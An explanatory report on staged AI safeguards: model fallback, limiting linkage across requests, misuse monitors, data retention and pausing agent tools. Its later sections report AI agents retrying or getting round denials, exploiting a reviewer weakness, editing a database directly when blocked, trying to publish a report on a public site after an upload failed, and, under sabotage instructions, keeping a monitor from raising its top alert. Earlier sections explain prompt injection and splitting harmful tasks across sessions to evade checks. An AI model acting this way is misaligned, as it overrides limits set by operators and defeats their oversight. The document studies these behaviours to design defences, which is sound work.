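In 2025, ChatGPT used the same rerouting mechanism for a different purpose, which was to move conversations to a more careful model that could also be more capable. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user showed signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines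 more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

Many users objected later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this category covered much more than acute distress. Turley said that the switch applied to one message at a time. He also said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users who didn't ask might never know that the model had changed.

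TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that paying customers were angry about losing the model they had selected and could not turn the routing off. One complained of "silent overrides" and said the model menu had become theatre. Some of these users were attached to GPT-4o's style, so even a more capable replacement could be worse for them.

In his statement, Turley explained the routing but didn't offer a way to opt out. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes how OpenAI also used detailed guides to teach a model how to respond to signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy emotional attachment. If the user's chosen model can handle such a conversation well, the system has less reason to switch. This approach is harder to apply to Fable's biology fallback, where the concern is what the stronger model can do.

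ChatGPT also limits the loss in a way that Anthropic doesn't, because it reroutes only a single message and sends the next ordinary question back to the chosen model. But the style of the replies may change twice within a few messages. Anthropic's approach at least avoids switching back and forth during a cybersecurity task that takes many turns.

### Fallback compared with refusal

The main advantage of fallback over refusal is that the user gets an answer and keeps the conversation. Most users rarely encounter a fallback. Anthropic's early data showed none in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

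The average loss of quality can be small too. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. But a toxicologist whose questions nearly all trigger a fallback is in effect using Opus 5, even with Fable selected. Anthropic warns people doing even routine cybersecurity work with Fable to expect frequent fallbacks.

*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a June 2026 article in the Interconnects newsletter, cautioned that users might not get the performance shown in Anthropic's published scores because some of their prompts would go to Opus 4.8. The article called the visible switches frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. Its strongest criticism was of a hidden limit on help with building language models. Willison reported that Anthropic was replacing that limit with a visible fallback.

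For developers, a refusal is predictable, whereas fallback can change the model in the middle of a task. Instructions that work well with one model may produce a different format or more mistakes with another. The user may also wait longer, because the blocked attempt comes first. If the weaker model doesn't support a feature that the request uses, the API usually rejects the request at the start, even if no classifier would have flagged it. Opus also can't read Fable's private reasoning, so it has to continue a long task without the reasoning behind the earlier steps. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

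Developers can reduce the uncertainty by naming a fallback model they have already tested. They should also record which model wrote each answer, so they can tell a fallback from a fault in their own product.

The choice also depends on how the answer will be used. A person who reads a weaker explanation of protein folding can ask again or look elsewhere, but an agent that rewrites a company's payment software overnight may build hours of work on a mistake the stronger model would not have made. For work like that, an operator may do better to leave fallback off and have the agent stop at the flagged step until someone reviews it.

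## Limiting what can be linked across requests

Narrowing and fallback deal with one request at a time, but some answers are harmless until someone combines them. Suppose a company lets staff ask an assistant about average pay but restricts questions about any one person's pay. An employee asks for the average in a department of ten, which is 60,000, and then for the average without Ana, which is 58,000. The rule allows both answers, but together they show that the ten earn 600,000 in total and the other nine earn 522,000, so Ana earns 78,000.

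A minimum group size doesn't help here. Even if every average had to cover at least nine people, both questions would be allowed, and someone could still work out Ana's pay from the difference between the groups.

A limit on overlap does help. The two groups share nine people, so a rule that no two groups may share more than three would block the second question. An asker could still work out Ana's pay, but it would be harder. If each group must have at least nine people, any average that includes Ana also includes at least eight others, whose pay the asker has to cancel out. Each further group can cancel at most three of them, so the asker needs at least three more questions.

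Even a strict overlap limit is easy to get round without a minimum group size. Suppose Ana and Ben earn 138,000 together, Ben and Chloe earn 110,000, and Ana and Chloe earn 128,000. No two pairs share more than one person. But adding the first and last totals and subtracting the middle one gives 156,000, which is twice Ana's pay.

The company could also add random noise to the answers. Suppose each average has an independent error with a standard deviation of 500, less than 1% of the department's average. To recover Ana's pay, the asker has to multiply one average by ten and the other by nine, which also multiplies their errors. The resulting estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 500 × √(10² + 9²), or about 6,700. The averages are still accurate enough for planning a budget, but the asker gets only a rough estimate of Ana's pay. The asker can probably still tell that she earns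 more than her colleagues do on average, since noise of this size would rarely produce a gap of 20,000. If the system draws new noise every time, someone who asks each question 100 times and averages the answers can cut the standard deviation to about 670.

### Auditing and privacy budgets

Designers of statistical databases call this problem inference control and have worked on it since the 1970s. One of their methods is query auditing, in which the system logs each person's questions and, before answering a new one, checks whether the answer would let that person calculate a protected figure. After giving the average for all ten people, it would refuse to give the average for nine of them, but it could still answer overlapping questions that don't reveal anyone's figure.

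However, the refusal can reveal the secret. Suppose someone learns that the highest salary among Ana, Ben and Chloe is 78,000, and then asks for the highest among Ben and Chloe. If that is also 78,000, the answer identifies nobody's pay and the auditor gives it. If it is lower, the answer would reveal that Ana earns 78,000, so the auditor refuses, and the asker can infer Ana's salary from the refusal. A safe auditor has to decide from the questions alone, so it refuses more often. A language model that answers every question in a series except the one that completes a harmful picture has the same problem, because its refusal shows which piece matters.

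Auditing also fails when people compare notes. One colleague can ask about the ten and another about the nine.

A privacy budget limits how much anyone can learn in total. It comes from differential privacy, a method introduced in 2006 that adds enough noise to each answer to hide the effect of any one person's data. Including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where the number ε (epsilon) sets the limit. With an epsilon of 0.1, the change is at most about 10.5%. The epsilons of successive answers add up, so a total budget of 1 allows ten such answers, after which the factor could reach about 2.7. The method works without predicting which answers someone will combine, but once the budget runs out, the system must refuse harmless questions too.

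Organisations first tried to protect people's privacy by deleting names from their data. This failed because unusual combinations of details could still identify someone, especially alongside information from elsewhere. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that filtering a language model's answers one by one has the same weakness.

### The Chinese Wall

In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described a rule for consultants who advise competing companies. Their "Chinese Wall" model puts the files of rival companies in the same conflict class. A new consultant may open any client's files. After reading one bank's files, the consultant can still read them and can also open an oil company's, but can no longer open those of any competing bank. Because access depends on what each consultant has already read, two consultants with the same job can end up with different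 permissions.

Brewer and Nash restrict writing as well as reading, because a consultant might copy a figure from the bank's files into a report for the oil company, where a colleague who advises a competing bank could find it. Under their rule, someone who can read identifiable information about one company can't write to another company's files.

The rule suits a staged response because it takes away nothing until there is a conflict, and nobody has to judge the consultant's intentions.

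### Keeping a model from combining information

An operator could apply the same rule to an agent, using software that blocks access to a rival's files once the agent has read a client's. A model also has an advantage over a consultant, because a new session without stored memory contains nothing from the last one.

Switching off memory is the simplest way to limit linkage, though users then have to explain their job, project or allergies again in each conversation. It may also prevent some false alarms. Anthropic's classifiers read stored memory too, so an old note about toxins could trigger a block in a conversation about something else.

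An operator can also divide a task between sessions and pass only a limited result from one to the next. For example, one session could read an applicant's medical report and return only "fit for the job" or "not fit", and another could write the offer letter. This fails if the first session saves its notes in a folder that the second can read. Brewer and Nash's writing rule was meant to stop this kind of leak.

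Sometimes only one combination of sources is dangerous. A company's assistant may need both the shift rota and the list of home addresses, but together they show when a particular employee's home is likely to be empty. The software that runs the tools can let the assistant use either source and then block the other for the rest of the session, which is safer than relying on an instruction to the model not to combine them.

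When an agent uses more than a few sources, the operator needs to track where data came from. Software labels each document, and anything the agent writes inherits the labels of everything it has read. A rule can then block, for example, an email that carries both the "medical" and "outside recipient" labels. But a model draws on its whole session at once, so nobody can be sure which document influenced which sentence. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so after an hour's work nearly everything the agent writes may carry every label. Short sessions with narrow results keep the labels useful.

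### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit of this kind to protect agents from prompt injection, in which an email, web page or file contains instructions meant to take over the agent that reads it. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input from sources that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
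- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Suppose a spam message tells an email assistant to collect its user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so the developer can stop it by removing any one of them. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft. Meta gives three more hypothetical designs:

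| Agent | What it can do freely | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the web and use the customer's private details | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent visits only web addresses that come from trusted sources |
| Web researcher | Read the web, fill in forms and send requests | The browser starts without saved logins, and the agent gets little private information |
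| Internal coding agent | Use and change some of the company's live systems | Software filters data by who wrote it, and people review material that it wrongly excludes |

An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access, then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate externally. The switch goes only one way, because hostile instructions from a web page may still be in the session and could cause the agent to leak internal data if it could still communicate. As with the consultants, the agent's restrictions depend on what it has already read. If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a fresh session, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

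The rule is easy to check because it depends on what the agent can do, not on how well it recognises an attack. But Meta warns that users may approve actions without reading them, and that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or the help it gives a malicious user. An agent could follow the rule and still answer a long series of questions for someone planning a crime.

### How much leaks over many answers

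The measures so far that restrict what the model can combine don't stop a user from saving the answers and combining them elsewhere. The provider may therefore also want to limit how much the answers reveal in total.

Glukhov and colleagues measure leakage by how much a model's answers increase an asker's confidence in a forbidden fact. If confidence rises from p to q, the leakage is q × log(q/p). With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives about 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% gives only 0.02. Confidence rises ninefold in both cases, but the asker in the second case still hardly believes the fact.

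Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any one answer to at most ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers, given in separate conversations, leak at most

kε + D

where D measures how far the answers depend on one another apart from their connection to the forbidden fact. In the salary example, D accounts for most of the danger. Each average reveals little about Ana, but the nine shared colleagues tie the averages together so closely that subtraction leaves her pay. Limits on overlap work by making D smaller. When it is zero, total leakage can grow no faster than the number of answers.

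Glukhov and colleagues show that such a safeguard is possible by describing one that randomly returns either the model's answer or nothing. The probability of an answer is ε divided by the most that any one answer could be expected to leak. Suppose D is zero, the worst answer leaks 0.5, and the provider will accept a total of 1 over 100 questions. Then ε is 0.01, and all users, including harmless ones, get answers to only 2% of their questions and 2% of the normal usefulness.

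Other safeguards could do better than randomly withholding answers, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any safeguard, the more a harmless user's question resembles the forbidden one, the less useful the answers can be. No provider could apply their formulas directly, because finding the worst case requires knowing what every possible attacker already believes. The formulas do explain why answers become so much less useful when a provider doesn't link requests. A provider that can't tell which answers went to the same person has to treat every answer as if it were one of a hundred given to that person.

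### Why the provider has to link requests

Someone can get past any check that covers only one request by splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. To detect this, the provider has to link requests, which users and operators may not want. Separate sessions and short data retention protect privacy, but they also remove the evidence needed to detect the splitting.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured the effect of separate sessions by giving nine models two harmful tasks, 20 times each, in three ways. Success meant obtaining at least half of the components the task required. The average success rate was 18.7% when the whole task came in one message, 26% when it came over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. Dividing the task made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Two tasks are too few to show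 how common the problem is, but the result suggests that a fresh session is not always the more cautious choice.

### Monitors that follow one user

The most direct solution is to keep a record for each user. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) first tested a detector that saw one request at a time. On the parts of tasks split across requests, its AUC was 0.60, or 0.76 after training on similar examples. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

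The researchers then stored each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30 out of as many as 400, and had a model read them together. The trained detector improved slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger general model improved from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because it was better at connecting the requests. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because ordinary questions soon push suspicious requests out of a record of recent ones. But a harmful user who also sends many harmless requests can still cause more false alarms.

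Isak and Dressman propose recording what a user has obtained instead of what they seem to want, because anyone can claim a good purpose. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, the system marks which components the user received and flags the user once they have received a chosen share of any list. Harmless sessions add no marks, so they can't dilute the record. A reviewer also gets a clear reason for the flag, such as the user having received four of six components.

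The marks are permanent, though, and many components are ordinary. One of Isak and Dressman's lists includes a form that collects login details and code that sends email. A web developer could easily build both within a year, for different clients. A permanent record therefore becomes less reliable the longer someone uses the service, and a provider would probably need to let the marks expire. A patient attacker could then wait for them to expire, so the expiry time should depend on how long the attack in question usually takes.

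### Flags that come too early

A record is useful only if the flag comes at the right time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested the timing of monitors' flags on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. A single model wrote most of the text. In each harmful transcript, they marked a window from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. A monitor got credit only if its first flag fell inside the window.

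On split tasks, a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged its overall intent had an AUC of 0.96, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 17% of harmful cases. Asking it to judge the agent's current action instead raised this to 43%, and the best design reached 50%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data. Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

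An early flag does less damage if it closes only one data source instead of ending the run. False alarms are a bigger problem, since the tests let monitors flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. If harm is as rare as in the earlier example, only roughly one flag in 10,000 would be correct, even with a monitor that catches 96% of harmful conversations. That is too few correct flags to justify even a middle stage, so a real system would need a much higher threshold or a second check.

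With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the harm became apparent. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms and describe monitoring as a form of surveillance over users. Whether the flags are false alarms depends on what the monitor is for. The refusal leaves nothing to stop in that conversation, but a refused request for malware is still evidence about what the same person may be doing in the next one.

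### Monitors that compare accounts

Both per-user designs above assume that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one identity, so they fail when one person has several accounts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a monitor that compares requests from different accounts as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses those numbers to find the nearest group of similar requests, whoever sent them. If the new request is suspicious enough, or its group has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one. The system compares each request with group summaries rather than every earlier request, so about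 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

In simulated traffic, this monitor caught attacks spread across accounts about 30% earlier than a standard one. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks in two months of adversarial testing, because the testers reused variations of the same prompt on different accounts. To show the need for such a monitor, Brown and colleagues cite a thirty-target campaign that Anthropic identified by piecing together evidence from separate sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent.

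However, the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulations had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, whereas a popular service could easily have thousands of times as many. Comparing accounts also lets a stranger's requests affect what a user gets. Thirty students doing the same computer-security assignment may look much like one attacker with thirty accounts. A match between accounts should therefore first prompt a closer check of the request, and the service should refuse only if that check finds a reason in the user's own activity.

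### OpenAI's safety context

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, factual notes that carry signs of danger from one conversation into later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when they bear on a serious concern, and doesn't use them as general memory. If someone talks about wanting to hurt a relative and the next day asks an ordinary-sounding question about that relative's routine, ChatGPT can respond more carefully because of the note.

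With the notes, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm in difficult tests that spanned several conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the gains are hard to interpret. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy matters because an error in a note can affect a later conversation in which nothing alarming has happened. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

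In May 2026 these notes covered only self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. By September, OpenAI was testing Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that brings together safety signals across conversations and seems to continue the same work. The published tests again involved self-harm and violence. For cybersecurity, OpenAI had by then improved how its safeguards handle context from other conversations and given its monitors a wider view of high-risk users.

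A short note is a good compromise between keeping a full transcript and keeping nothing. It holds much less private information than a transcript, and the model can use it to narrow one answer without restricting the whole account. It works best when one sentence can describe the danger, as it often can with a threat or a suicidal statement. A technical task split across several requests is harder to summarise, because nobody knows in advance which harmless-looking part will matter.

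### Who keeps the record

Linking requests over time requires storing them or something derived from them. Many businesses don't want the AI provider to store this data, because they handle medical records, financial data or unpublished research. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later said it would let these customers keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud companies instead.

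OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the content stays in storage that the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

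By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and answers. As of late November 2026, its documentation listed these alternatives for approved customers:

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Review by OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention | OpenAI doesn't keep it | None |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | None, unless the customer shares the content |
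| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | None, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag | Possible for flagged content |

OpenAI always keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, even for customers with zero-retention options. It can also withdraw those options from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It uses Safety Retention only to investigate or prevent severe risks.

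Private Safety Processing reduces how many people can read a customer's data, but automated systems still link the requests. The process also makes mistakes harder to correct, because OpenAI sees only a category and a severity level. It can't tell whether a flag was a false alarm unless the customer sends the content, which a hospital may not be free to do. Storing each customer's data separately may also make it harder to spot an attacker who works through several companies at once.

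### Shared accounts

A system that keeps a record for each account can mistake one person for another. Suppose a teenager uses the family's ChatGPT account to talk about self-harm, and a parent later asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller. Some confusion is tolerable in this case because a cautious answer barely inconveniences the parent and might protect the child. It is less tolerable when two researchers in a university laboratory share an account, and one asks about growing a virus while the other asks about spraying equipment for a greenhouse. Both requests are ordinary, but together they may look like one person gathering what is needed for a weapon.

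Operators can prevent much of this by sending the provider a separate code for each end user, as OpenAI already allows. A shared login has no such code, so the provider should treat the link between two requests from it as weaker evidence. Requiring everyone to verify their identity would help with shared accounts and make it harder for one person to open several accounts, but it would also end anonymous use for people with good reasons for it, such as someone asking about abuse at home.

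Evidence from linked requests often justifies a closer look but seldom a severe penalty. A narrower answer to the next related question, or temporary extra checks on the account, leaves the user with most of the service if the link turns out to be wrong.

### People whose work is combining information

Limits on linkage affect most users very little, since someone who asks for a recipe and then for help with a spreadsheet doesn't need the assistant to connect the two requests. They mainly hinder people whose job is to link information from different sources. An epidemiologist may have to match hospital admissions with home addresses, and a fraud investigator may have to match invoices with staff bank accounts, so letting them see each source only separately is hardly better than refusing.

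For this kind of work, the operator can allow the data to be combined but restrict the output. An approved session with no outside communication matches the admissions with the addresses and returns only the number of cases in each district, so the epidemiologist gets the map without seeing anyone's address. The operator still has to set a minimum size for each district and limit how far districts in different requests can overlap. Otherwise, the epidemiologist could find a single patient the same way the asker found Ana's salary.

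## Pausing one tool, data source or action

A pause temporarily disables one tool, data source or action and leaves the rest of the system working. Suppose an AI research assistant is writing about a crop disease, and its web searches shift to ways of growing the fungus in bulk. The operator can suspend the search tool while the assistant keeps writing from the papers it already has. Limiting linkage would instead leave the search tool available but keep its results separate from other material.

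Suspending a tool is easy, but it is harder to close the other routes to the same result, leave unfinished work in a usable state and make sure that someone eventually reopens the pathway.

### Every route to the same result

Suppose an energy company asks an agent to move 60 customers from a discontinued tariff to its replacement. For each customer, the agent changes a tariff code and a monthly payment. The company doesn't let agents touch bank details, and partway through the job a monitor flags what looks like an attempt to edit them. The company decides to pause the agent's permission to change customer records. The agent may have several ways to do that:

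| Pathway | Can it change a customer record? | During the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Database tool, reading | No | Open |
| Database tool, writing | Yes | Closed |
| Command line on the company's server | Yes, if it can reach the database password | Open only without the password |
| Shared folder that feeds a nightly import | Yes, by the next morning | Reading only |
| Sub-agents | Yes, if they have their own permissions | Same limits as the main agent |
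| Email to staff | Indirectly, if a colleague makes the change on request | Drafts only |
| Web search | No | Open |

The operator should list every pathway that could lead to the result it wants to prevent, because different tools can produce the same result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt. An operator who paused only the internal drive to prevent a leak could cause a worse one if the model then turned to a public site.

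General-purpose tools are the hardest to place on such a list, because a command line can do almost anything the other tools can. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. When a session enters this mode, the software suspends any standing permission that lets the agent run any code, because the agent could use it to bypass the classifier.

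ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode closes a group of pathways because they can all send data out. It protects against prompt injection, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls it "deterministic", meaning its restrictions don't depend on a model recognising an attack. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for a small group of security-conscious users and later extended it to personal accounts, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is now rolling out Lockdown Mode to more ChatGPT users*.

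OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes the setting as of December 2026. Browsing works only on stored copies of web pages. Deep research and agent mode are off, ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, and users can't give code written in its Canvas editor access to the network. ChatGPT also stops fetching images from the web, because even the address in an image request can carry data. Memory, uploaded files and image generation still work.

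The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, and in managed workspaces any apps the administrators allow remain available. Hostile instructions in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, even if they can't send data out.

People with personal accounts can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, while members of a managed workspace need its owner to remove them from the restricted role. Letting users lift the restriction makes sense when it is meant to protect them, but would not if the provider had paused a tool because it suspected the user.

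### What models do after a denial

OpenAI tested how its models respond when the system denies an action. In Codex, a second model called Auto-review approves or rejects the agent's requests to act outside its restricted workspace. Each test began just after Auto-review had rejected an action and instructed the agent not to attempt anything similar. The agent passed if it stopped or looked for a safer way to do the task, and failed if it tried much the same action again or got round the denial.

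At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs. It mostly retried similar commands, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited a weakness in the testers' Auto-review setup. Astra never failed. In a slightly updated version of the test later in September, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 7.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%. GPT-6 Luna sometimes tried to get past the reviewer but never succeeded, and Astra and GPT-6 Sol never tried.

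The models did much worse when the workplace software blocked them with an access error or a content restriction. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the external safeguards that might have stopped the agent. The two tests used different tasks, so the wording of the denial may explain only part of the gap. Still, an operator loses nothing by making a pause explicit. "Access denied" looks like a fault to work around, so a better message would be: "Your permission to change customer records is paused for review. Do not change them by any other route. You may continue to read them and to draft the summary."

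Astra had no failures on the first test, which OpenAI built after it had finished training the model. That timing strengthens the result, but OpenAI says the lack of failures doesn't show that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that on most of the tests where OpenAI analysed the reasoning behind good behaviour, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write out thoughts about oversight that seemed to lead to that behaviour. If a model respects a denial because it suspects a test, it might not respect one in ordinary work.

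OpenAI simulated ordinary work by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged task, Astra had to add fake users to a test system. When it couldn't get access through the normal route, it edited the underlying database directly. The energy company's agent could do the same with the company's customer records.

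### Enforcing the pause outside the model

A pause should therefore work even if the model ignores it. Telling the model not to use a tool that still works only restates the limits. The surest way to pause is to block the action itself, for example by cancelling the agent's database password or having the database reject its changes.

Claude Code offers both kinds of control. If a user types "don't push", meaning that the agent must not send its code to the shared repository, the classifier will block matching actions until the user lifts the limit. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, and the software may drop the message containing it when shortening the history of a long session. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, because it applies in every mode. In one configuration, however, the agent can still write a command in a form that the rule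 doesn't match. Cancelling a password avoids this problem because it works however the agent words the command.

The model that decides whether an action may go ahead should not be the one doing the task. OpenAI explains that it trains the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

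The operator must also choose what happens when the reviewer fails. Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it. Allowing the action by default would let work continue, but it would also reopen the pathway whenever the reviewer crashed.

### Forty of sixty records

Suppose the energy company's pause takes effect when the agent has updated 40 of the 60 records and is partway through the 41st. That customer could be left with the new tariff but the old monthly payment. Databases prevent this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If each customer's update is one transaction, the pause can't leave a record half updated.

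The company could instead put all 60 updates into one transaction, so that a pause would cancel them all. But this could lock staff out of the records while the agent runs, and it can't recall an email that the agent has already sent.

With 40 records changed and 20 unchanged, the company has three choices.

The operator can finish the job, but letting the agent do it would give up the protection of the pause. If the tariff change itself isn't in doubt, a member of staff or a simple script could update the last 20 records instead.

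A script can undo the 40 changes if there is a copy of the old values and someone other than the paused agent runs it. The script should restore only the fields that the agent changed, and only where they still contain what the agent wrote, because a customer may have changed address since and restoring whole records would erase the new one. It can't undo anything outside the database, such as letters announcing the new tariff.

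Or it can hold everything as it is and list which customers are on which tariff. That is safe here because each customer has a valid tariff either way. It would be unsafe if the agent had been moving money and had taken it out of 60 accounts but paid it into only 40.

The costs depend on the deadline. Suppose bills go out at midnight, fixing a faulty record after billing costs $500, and billing a customer on the old tariff costs $5. Every record the agent updates is faulty if the flag is correct, and none is if it is a false alarm. Let p be the chance that the flag is correct, and assume the agent finishes any remaining updates. The table gives expected costs for two values of p, which are close to the chances of harm after one flag and after two in the earlier classifier example.

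| State at midnight | Expected cost | If p is 0.2% | If p is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 updated | 60 × $500 × p | $60 | $2,400 |
| 40 updated, 20 not | 40 × $500 × p + 20 × $5 | $140 | $1,700 |
| All 60 on the old tariff | 60 × $5 | $300 | $300 |

Finishing, undoing the changes and holding all cost $300 when p is 1%. Finishing is cheapest when p is lower, and undoing is cheapest when it is higher. At the deadline, holding can be cheapest only if undoing the changes is expensive.

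Before midnight, though, holding has almost no downside and keeps both other choices open. A reviewer who opens a few of the 40 records will probably learn whether the flag was correct, and can then finish or undo with little risk of choosing wrongly. The company should therefore hold first, set the reviewer a deadline before the bills go out, and decide in advance what to do if nobody has looked by then.

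The agent can help with the review because it can still read the records and list what it has done. The reviewer should check that list against the database's own log, since the agent's conduct is in question.

An abrupt shutdown at the same moment would also leave 40 records changed and 20 unchanged, but the list of finished customers would be lost if the agent had kept it only in its session. A half-changed 41st record might remain, along with a temporary file of customer details, a login that still works, or a sub-agent that nobody told to stop. A scheduled email could go out the next day telling all 60 customers that their tariff had changed.

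Restarting the task can do more damage than stopping it. A new session with no record of the first 40 customers will begin again at the top of the list. This does no harm if the task is to set each payment to $50, but if it is to add $5 to each payment, those 40 customers will pay the increase twice. The agent should save its progress outside the session after every record, which also protects the company against power cuts and software crashes.

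### Held responses and paused tasks at OpenAI

The smallest pause holds a single response while a check runs. OpenAI described how this worked for some GPT-5.6 models in June 2026. When a request involving biology or cybersecurity triggered an extra check, Codex told the user that the answer might take longer. The answer then either continued or was replaced by a notice that the system couldn't show it.

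Holding a response doesn't leave records partly changed, so the main drawback is the wait. This drawback grew when the checks covered a whole account, because they then ran on every request to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models. A security researcher might have to wait even for help with something unrelated, such as a holiday itinerary. OpenAI also planned to apply these account-wide checks across ChatGPT and Codex together. The checks ended after a period without enough new risky activity, but further flags extended that period, and reporting a mistake didn't lift them immediately.

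Users who didn't want to wait could sometimes retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that didn't use the extra checks. They chose whether to switch, unlike the Codex customers whom OpenAI had moved to GPT-5.2 without telling them.

With Astra, OpenAI can also pause an agent's whole task. The monitor that watches for misconduct by the model can stop the affected conversation when it detects a potentially serious problem. What happens next depends on the product:

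| Where the agent runs | What the monitor can do | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Pause or end the task | In some cases the user reviews the agent's actions and decides whether to resume |
| API, with a continuous record of the conversation | Stop the task | Nobody can resume the conversation |
| API, with separate requests that OpenAI can't connect | Send an alert | The task continues unless the operator stops it |
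| Chat Completions, an older API interface | Nothing, because the monitor doesn't cover it | The task continues |

In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor stays on after the user resumes, so one approval doesn't exempt the rest of the task. However, the user may have to decide with little information, because OpenAI's privacy commitments, including those to customers whose data it doesn't keep, sometimes prevent it from giving a detailed explanation.

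An operator using the API gets something closer to the abrupt shutdown. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* suggests giving someone a way to review what the agent did before the conversation stopped. If the energy company's agent ran this way, the company would need its own log and a new session to handle the 20 remaining customers. It would also need to know which interface its software used, because it might be relying on a pause that some interfaces don't support.

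Several more records may also change before the monitor's pause takes effect. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. A monitor can pause only the actions it detects. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to secretly carry out sabotage, the model sometimes kept the company's internal monitor from assigning the top priority level, which pages the security team.

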